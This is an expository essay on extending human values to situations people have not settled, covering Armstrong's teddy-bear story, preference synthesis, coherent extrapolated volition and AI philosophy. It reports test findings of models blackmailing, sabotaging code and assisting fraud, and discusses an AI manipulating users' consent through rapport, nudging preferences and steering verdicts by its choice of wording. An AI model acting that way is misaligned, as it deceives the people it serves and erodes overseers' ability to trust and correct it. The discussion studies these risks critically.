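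Training on situations that resemble a test makes the test's results even harder to interpret. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training lowered the rate of harmful actions in the test but did not improve behaviour in a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the same tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say this does not guarantee safety elsewhere. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe four further kinds of failure in agents running leading models from several companies, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

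Tests are more informative when they put the candidate values in conflict and vary the stakes. Baines and colleagues did this by raising the price of the crew that the charter required. As the price rose, the copy without conflicting examples kept choosing that crew, while the copy with them increasingly switched to the cheapest one. The two copies would have looked much more alike at a small price difference.

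## Extending values where people have no settled answer

The tests described so far had right answers. The CoinRun agent was supposed to get the coin, and Alice did not want her robot to drive into lava, even though she had never thought about lava. But people will also meet situations where they don't know what they want.

### The AI chief executive and its teddies

Armstrong made up a story to put his readers in this position. A company trains an AI chief executive to raise its share price, using examples of good and bad business decisions. The system leaves the stock ticker alone and has the company make partly sentient teddy bears, using cloned human brain tissue, to serve as personal assistants and companions. The company hands out prototypes at its annual shareholder meeting, and everything that follows is part of the system's plan. The public reacts badly, the government bans further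 production, and the company closes, leaving the shareholders with the only such teddies in existence. The teddies bring their owners prestige, listen to them sympathetically and run their social media accounts so well that the owners become more popular.

In training, a higher share price meant that shareholders were better off. The system's goal splinters when the price is zero and they may be better off anyway. Suppose a shareholder had shares worth £10,000 and would not sell her teddy for less than £15,000. Her shares have lost £10,000, but she is £5,000 better off overall if we count what the teddy is worth to her. Armstrong finds this unexpected but not morally surprising. Someone can estimate what the teddies are worth to their owners, compare that with the value of the lost shares, and check that the system made the comparison sensibly.

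People have no settled judgement about whether anyone should make such creatures at all, and few have ever thought about it. Armstrong says the question lies outside the "human training distribution", the real and imagined situations about which people have at least vague preferences. The brain tissue makes him uncomfortable, but he notes that the teddies are not human and that people already keep pets. He would want to know whether the teddies can suffer and what, if anything, they want. He thinks he could end up either for or against making them.

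Those facts would help, but two people who agreed on all of them could still disagree if one compared the teddies to pets and the other to servants bred to obey. Armstrong expects people's verdicts to depend on which comparison comes to mind first and how they heard about the case. He also thinks people rarely extend their values in stupid ways, such as concluding that hacking the stock ticker is the moral thing to do. But he concedes that people are more likely than AI systems to extend their values into something actively evil.

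A system can't avoid the question just by refusing to make teddies. Armstrong imagines a superintelligent system that sets up a company as cheaply as it can, and predicts that one recruit will spend the salary on making teddies at home. The system could hire someone else for more money. Whether it should depends on how bad the teddies are.

### Happiness in unfamiliar worlds

Suppose a computer runs a copy of a contented person for one minute, deletes it and starts another. A thousand copies would have almost 17 hours of pleasant experience in total, but none would have a future, and their memories would all come from somebody else's life. The computer would have produced a lot of happiness if happiness is pleasant experience, but it might have produced none if happiness requires a life that is going well. We can't tell which meaning to use from how people have used the word so far, because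 every pleasant minute has been part of someone's longer life.

Armstrong thinks the way to extend human values to unsettled questions is partly a choice. He told AXRP that the number of possible extensions is always huge and growing, but that he needs only one that is adequate and survivable. Nobody knows exactly how to balance liberty against the absence of pain across the universe, yet he thinks a vast range of trade-offs would lead to very good worlds. Similarly, he regards the number of human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth as undefined for most people, because they have never worked it out. But he says most of the answers they might give would not lead to a world without art or a world without people.

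Legal equality shows how much a value that now seems settled can depend on choice. People have strong feelings about fairness, but these conflict and depend on how someone tells the story. Armstrong thinks people built legal equality from some of those feelings and left others aside, and that they might build something quite different if they started again from the same feelings. He thinks the idea has been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is clear, and that it would have been harder if many Neanderthals were still alive. In such cases, he suggests, people could draw the boundary widely or prevent the awkward cases from ever existing. The government in the teddy story chose prevention, which works only for cases that someone notices in time.

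People can easily agree that an extension is bad if it counts a statue as happy. The minute-long copies are a harder case, because some people would welcome a universe full of them and others would call it a catastrophe. So people can disagree about which extensions are adequate, as well as about which adequate one is best.

### What a "true" reward function could mean

Franklin and colleagues wrote about inferring the true reward function. A moral realist, who believes that moral questions have correct answers whatever anyone thinks, can take this literally. On this view, there is a fact about whether the company may make its teddies, and the system has to estimate it. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, accepts that realism would make alignment a problem of estimation. But he argues that realists disagree radically about the moral facts, and that nobody knows how to check that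 a system has found those facts instead of the biases of the people in its data.

Anti-realists deny that such independent facts exist, so they must mean something else by "true". They could define the true reward function as whatever a certain procedure, such as long reflection under good conditions, would produce. The question about teddies then has an answer, but somebody must choose the procedure. Spizzirri raises this problem for constructivists, who hold that moral truths are products of rational procedures. Leading constructivists disagree about what the procedure produces, and data about people's behaviour can't show which of them is right.

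People may also have real values but no true reward function. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. If he was right, any function that scores every outcome on a single scale will misrepresent them. Spizzirri points out that a system may be unsure which utility function a person has without considering that the person may have none. This applies to inverse reward design and most of the other cautious methods, which spread their uncertainty over reward functions. But Spizzirri treats Berlin's view as more settled than it is, and acknowledges that the system still has to pick one action even if the view is correct.

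Armstrong uses the idea more modestly. In the AXRP interview, he put the "real" human value function in inverted commas and described it as something a system could define after it had finished extending people's values. The function need not have existed at the start. The system could look back and classify people's feedback as reliable where it had pointed towards the final result and unreliable elsewhere. Armstrong wants the process to look, in retrospect, like ordinary learning from evidence, because agents that change their goals in other ways tend to behave badly.

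In retrospect, whichever value survives can look like the true one. In an online discussion, Armstrong gave the example of contraception, which separated sex from having children. Most people today seem to think that enjoying sex without having children preserves what mattered. But Armstrong expects that a survey taken before contraception would have found very mixed answers, and some people still disagree.

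### Armstrong's 2019 research agenda

In 2019, Armstrong published a research agenda for building one person's utility function, which scores outcomes much as a reward function does. He insisted that the system would construct this function, not discover it, because he thought it dangerous to assume that an ideal one existed when nobody had a method for finding it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI system would do most of the inferring, but people would have to supply the right assumptions and the method of synthesis.

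The system starts with partial preferences, which compare two situations in one respect and ignore everything else, as in "I don't want to go down that alley, in case I get mugged". It looks for these comparisons in the person's mental models, because it can't distinguish wishes from mistakes by behaviour alone. Treating these comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption. Each partial preference is weighted by how strongly the person feels about it.

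People have only a few such comparisons in mind at once, so the system finds more by working out how they would answer short hypothetical questions. Armstrong calls these "one-step" hypotheticals because they change a person's state of mind only slightly. A long conversation about teddies, by contrast, could create a preference the person never had. He also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, where familiar concepts may no longer fit.

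Next, the system groups similar preferences and extends each one to every possible situation, where it still applies only to the feature it concerns. A fear of muggers might become a general dislike of violence, pain and theft. Some concepts have to be replaced before they can be extended. A preference for "natural" products makes little sense in a very different world, but people usually associate "natural" with "healthy", "traditional" and "non-polluting", which extend better.

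Happiness is hard to extend to unfamiliar worlds. One reader said that he valued positive conscious experiences, but couldn't extend this to all possible worlds because he couldn't tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind that was having one. He didn't see how standard machine learning could do it either. Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't do it yet, and said that the problem belonged to the earlier part of the agenda on working out what the symbols in a person's mental models refer to. The problem is no easier there, because to work out what "happiness" refers to in a world of minute-long copies, the system has to decide what the word should cover.

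The system then puts the extended preferences on a common scale, multiplies them by their weights and adds them up. Armstrong expects the sum to produce compromises. For example, someone with both altruistic and murderous urges might do charity work and play aggressive online games.

Preferences about preferences, such as "I want to be more generous", raise or lower the weights of other preferences. The system applies them in order, so that none can change its own weight. People may also have preferences about the method itself, such as wanting a simple moral system. Finally, the designers check the result for disasters, using any considerations that did not fit into the earlier steps.

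*Full toy model for preference learning* works through these steps with a robot that sorts rubes and bleggs into bins as a conveyor belt carries them past. The robot prefers a rube in the rube bin to one on the floor, and one on the floor to one on the belt. The strength of each preference varies with the phrasing of the question, so the model records an average and a spread. The robot has no preference between bleggs on the belt and bleggs elsewhere, so by default the method gives the two groups the same average value. But the robot dislikes seeing bleggs move along the belt, so those at the start of it get a positive value for no good reason. The robot also prefers that only the bins matter, which removes the belt from the utility function.

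Then purple cubes and purple eggs arrive. The robot could ignore them, treat a purple cube as partly a rube and scale the reward accordingly, or sort the purple objects into two spare bins between the others. The best way to extend the robot's values depends on the learning method, the designers' default choices or the robot's own preferences about preferences. The agenda therefore makes the options explicit, but it may leave the choice to a default that nobody thought about.

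### How the weights change the answer

Even two preferences are enough to show how much the weights matter. In *Very different, very adequate outcomes* (2019), Armstrong considers an AI system that maximises

U(q) = q × P + (1 − q) × H

where P is how well a person's preferences are satisfied, H is how much pleasure the person gets, and q is the weight on preferences. Suppose a novelist could spend her life on difficult books, on a mixture of writing and leisure, on one long holiday, or on a drug that keeps her blissful and idle. The scores for P and H here are invented.

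| Life | P | H | Total, q = 5% | Total, q = 20% | Total, q = 50% | Total, q = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult books | 10 | 2 | 2.40 | 3.60 | 6.00 | **8.40** |
| Mixture | 7 | 7 | 7.00 | 7.00 | **7.00** | 7.00 |
| Long holiday | 2 | 10 | 9.60 | **8.40** | 6.00 | 3.60 |
| Drug | 0 | 10.2 | **9.69** | 8.16 | 5.10 | 2.04 |

Each of the four lives scores highest at some weight. A preference about preferences can also change which one does. If the novelist starts with equal weights but wants her work to matter more to her than comfort, and this raises q to 65%, the difficult books score 7.2 and the mixture scores 7.

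The common scale matters as much as the weights. Suppose chemists improve the drug so that it gives 100 units of pleasure, and the system rescales H so that the best available option scores 10. The holiday, the mixture and the books now score 1, 0.7 and 0.2 for pleasure. With equal weights, the mixture falls to 3.85 and the books win with 5.1, just ahead of the drug at 5, so the novelist would end up with a different life because of a drug she doesn't take.

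Armstrong suggests that combining the scores with a smoothed version of the minimum might work better than adding them. With an unsmoothed minimum, each life gets the lower of its two original scores, so the mixture gets 7, the books and the holiday get 2, and the drug gets 0.

Armstrong argues that the outcomes for q between 5% and 95% would differ enormously but none would be really bad. With q close to 0, people would be happy but would no longer matter as agents. With q close to 100%, they might get everything they chose and still be miserable. A reader asked why 5% was not already too close to 0. With the novelist's scores, 5% is too close, because the drug scores higher overall whenever q is below about 9%. At 5%, her life would be pleasant enough until somebody invented the drug, so whether a weight is adequate also depends on what options exist.

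The reader added that if P is the correct utility function, and reducing q from 100% to 5% halves it, then that reduction is as bad as a 50% risk of losing everything. Armstrong replied that no q is "true", because people have some of each kind of value and can judge q only by their other, equally unsettled preferences. He conceded that his account was still vague, and said the important thing was for every preference to have some influence on the future.

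They were really disagreeing about whether a correct function exists. If one does, people could lose half the value of the future without noticing. Otherwise there is no such hidden loss, although someone who cares much more about preferences than about pleasure could still object to a q of 5%.

### Idealising the person instead

Coherent extrapolated volition works in the opposite order, idealising people first and then inferring their values. *Coherent extrapolated volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that an AI system should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. "Value extrapolation" can also have this meaning, as in the online wiki entry *Value Extrapolation* (pedrochaves and TerminalAwareness), which uses the term for an account of what human values would be under ideal circumstances.

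Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, starts with a friend who asks for orange juice. The refrigerator contains only lemonade, so you bring that, because it is what your friend would want if they knew what you know. The proposal extends this to what people would want if they had more factual knowledge, more time to consider arguments, and more self-knowledge. Someone who wants revenge on another family might give it up after a long talk about how revenge affects civilisations. Someone who thinks they want to outlaw green shoes out of goodness might change their mind on seeing how much of that wish came from bitterness.

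"Coherent" means that the system acts where people's idealised wishes agree. Nearly everyone might object to being turned into paperclips, so the system should prevent that. If people's idealised wishes still differ on pizza toppings, it should leave toppings alone. But leaving a matter alone sometimes favours one side. If idealised people still disagreed about the teddies, a system that did nothing would let some people make them, which is what the others object to.

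Yudkowsky thinks a small group that strongly opposes cruelty to animals should be able to outweigh a majority that barely cares, so he does not intend a simple majority vote. But a bargaining procedure that takes strong preferences into account can also reward people with cruel preferences. Suppose the parties compare every deal with a lottery that makes one person dictator. If 1% of people would create a hell that is 100 times as bad as a good future is good, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to everyone else. That is worse than no future, so they would give the 1% almost anything to avoid the lottery. Thomas Cederborg pointed out this flaw in one suggested procedure, and in 2023 Yudkowsky agreed that it was reason enough not to start from such a lottery. Armstrong has suggested removing people's preferences for harming others before combining their utility functions.

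Armstrong's main objection is that the idealisation itself may tend towards bad end points. For example, someone might wish to be less anxious. A calmer version of that person might see no use for grief, and the next version might see no use for close attachments, since these lead to grief. Each version approves of the next change. The last one cares about very little and has no wish to go back, so the procedure would stop there and appear to have succeeded. Armstrong accepts that Yudkowsky's more recent version of the procedure has less of this problem.

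Yudkowsky also treats extrapolated volition as an account of what "right" means. On this account, the result can't be wrong if the designers have idealised people correctly. A terrible result would show that they had not, and they could then reject it and try another definition. But the Arbital article warns against making a dozen attempts, since the first to pass would probably be the first whose remaining flaws the designers couldn't see. Partly for such reasons, Yudkowsky does not recommend extrapolated volition for the first advanced AI system.

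Armstrong's 2019 agenda avoids some of this danger by staying close to the person as they are now. Its hypothetical questions are short, and it includes all of the person's preferences, so a strong wish to keep their attachments would count against a result that lacks them. This also means it can't improve people much. It removes preferences that rest on false beliefs, but Armstrong accepts that an evil person would get an evil utility function. He also lists moral growth as an unsolved problem, because a fixed utility function leaves little room for it.

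Armstrong's later work on extending concepts is less protected against a value passing through many changes of world model, each reasonable, and ending up somewhere its original holders would have hated. Checking each extension against the original training situations would help, as it did for the sorting machine. But Armstrong told AXRP that deciding whether a concept has extended well is itself a value judgement, which must also be extended. He also listed idealised human feedback as one possible way to choose between extensions, and a system that relied on it could reach the same bad end points as Yudkowsky's.

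### AI systems that do philosophy

People already use philosophy to extend concepts to strange cases. A philosopher might propose that knowledge is justified true belief, test this against an odd example, and then revise either the definition or their judgment about the example. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that AI systems will have to do a lot of this. He says they need to be capable of human-like philosophy, by which he means the kind people would endorse on reflection, and disposed to do it instead of some other kind.

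Carlsmith says "human-like" instead of "correct" because there may be no correct way to extend some concepts. His example is whether it is permissible to use pigs in medical experiments. Different ways of refining the same moral concepts could lead to different answers, and people may care about following their own way even if nothing makes it objectively right. They also have no clear description of it. He therefore compares teaching it to raising someone in a culture rather than to teaching science or mathematics.

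He expects very advanced systems to acquire the capability by default, since a system that is better than people at everything is also better at this. He worries more about the disposition, because a system could know exactly how people would extend the concept of honesty and still extend it differently.

Carlsmith thinks many philosophical mistakes in extending values would be tolerable. He would rather build systems that follow instructions than systems that people trust to run the universe, and the concepts of an instruction-following system need to work only in the cases it will actually face. A system that tries to be honest will meet fewer bizarre cases than one that tries to be as honest as possible. The most dangerous behaviour, such as killing people or escaping human control, is also easy to recognise as wrong, and a system that is unsure can often ask.

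He adds that less may be at stake in edge cases. If someone who values life comes across a self-replicating pattern in a computer program, whatever makes it doubtful that the pattern is alive may also make the pattern matter less. This seems right for the pattern but not for the teddies, which are a hard case largely because nobody knows whether they can suffer. If they can, their pain may matter as much as a pet's.

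Carlsmith's main example of a philosophical mistake that could ruin the future is manipulation. He thinks it would be a permanent catastrophe if AI systems systematically manipulated people, yet people have only a rough idea of where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Brainwashing clearly counts as manipulation, but emotional rhetoric is harder to classify. A system that can predict how someone will react to every sentence will constantly have to judge what counts as manipulation. It can't always ask for guidance, because the situation may be too complicated to explain or there may be no time. The system may also know that one wording of its question will get a "yes" and another a "no", in which case choosing the wording raises the same question about manipulation.

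This also limits a plan Carlsmith otherwise favours, to build safe systems first and then have them help with the harder philosophy. Those systems will already be in a position to manipulate the researchers they work with. He proposes training on good examples of people extending concepts in practice, getting skilled people to evaluate the reasoning, and studying how systems behave when they reflect on their own principles.

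One commenter on the essay doubted that these tools would be enough. Human evaluation is slow, and a system much smarter than its evaluators could learn to impress them instead of reasoning well. The commenter also argued that people disagree so much about philosophy, and about how to do it, that much of philosophy must be wrong. Developers would have to impose their own tradition on everyone, reproduce the whole range of traditions, or find some compromise, and none of these options seemed acceptable to the commenter. Carlsmith treats the question of whose philosophy to use as a version of whose values to use, and leaves both open.

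Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic, arguing in part that AI systems could make progress quickly because philosophy needs no experiments. Carlsmith draws nearly the opposite lesson from this. Events eventually show whether a forecast was right, but no later observation shows that an ethical conclusion was mistaken, so it is hard to tell whether the system is making progress at all.

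### When using a system splits a concept

The computer that ran minute-long copies split the concept of happiness by creating something new. Spizzirri argues that people's use of ordinary AI systems will be enough to split other concepts too, and gives two examples.

Developers train a system to be transparent, which at the time means explaining its reasoning clearly. Later systems can give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how they reached their answers. "Transparent" could now mean either clear or faithful, and the training did not distinguish between them.

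Developers also train an assistant to get users' consent before it does anything important. At first, consent means explicit approval. The assistant then becomes part of people's lives and builds emotional rapport with them, because trusting users are easier to assist. Users start to approve things they would never have approved without the relationship. Their approval is still explicit, but it is less clear that they chose freely.

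Spizzirri distinguishes this from ordinary distribution shift, which developers can in principle correct with new data. Here new data don't help, because users who are asked whether they consented will apply the old concept and answer "yes". This is part of what he calls the specification trap, which combines three difficulties. Behaviour doesn't show what people ought to value, their values conflict without a common measure, and a fixed description of those values goes out of date as the system changes the world. He argues that the known remedies for each difficulty are still subject to the others. For example, a system can avoid ranking conflicting values by pursuing several objectives at once, but the meanings of those objectives may change.

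He overstates how new these distinctions are. Con artists have always won people's trust to get their explicit approval, and people often sincerely give false explanations of their own behaviour. Developers could have included such cases in the training data. AI systems may make them far more common and harder to spot, but that is often the familiar problem of features that occurred together in training separating afterwards. His argument is stronger for distinctions that nobody has foreseen, since no one can include examples of those.

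The trap, as Spizzirri describes it, applies only to written or learned values that stop changing in response to what the system does. He thinks fixed values are often adequate for limited tools that people supervise.

### Revising values as cases arise

If fixed values cause the trouble, people could keep revising them. They redefined death when advances in surgery meant that a stopped heart no longer always meant death, and they didn't have to settle the new definition a century in advance. Carlsmith thinks something similar about the future in general: people have never known the whole path, but they need to take the next few steps well.

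Spizzirri thinks this is the right direction but that current methods fall short. If developers collect new judgements about consent every January, and the assistant becomes much better at winning people's trust in March, it will work towards the old idea of consent for ten months. Faster updates would shorten the delay, but Spizzirri argues that even continuous updates would not be enough if the system still treated values as a target that somebody else supplies. He wants systems whose values form through their dealings with people and whose concepts can change along with them. He leaves open whether anyone can build one. It is also unclear how such a system would do better with consent, since it could revise the concept to suit itself.

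The more serious limit on revision is that the AI system may influence it. Suppose 70% of people approve of the teddies when the system calls them companions grown from cultured cells, but 30% approve when it calls them servants made with human brain tissue. The system could then determine the result by choosing the description, and a rule against lying would not prevent this because both descriptions are accurate. The system could try both on different groups and report that the answer depends on the wording. That would show that people have no settled view, but the system would still have chosen which two descriptions to compare.

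In his 2019 agenda, Armstrong expected that if a machine told people what they really preferred, many would reject the answer simply because it came from a machine. He suggested involving them in constructing it. He also wondered whether, if the utility function seemed safe, designers might want the system to nudge people's preferences subtly towards it. A reader objected that people who discovered this would trust the system less and rebel more. Also, if the system moves people towards its answer, their later agreement is no longer evidence that the answer was good. Elsewhere in the agenda, Armstrong wanted to remove any incentive for the system to influence what it learns.

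Asking people before the system has influenced them avoids this, but they may then know too little. If the company had asked its shareholders about the teddies before the annual meeting, they would have had to guess what living with one was like. A year later they would know, but a year of confiding in a sympathetic listener might have influenced their answers. Even the £15,000 that one shareholder wants for her teddy may partly reflect how good it is at making her want to keep it.
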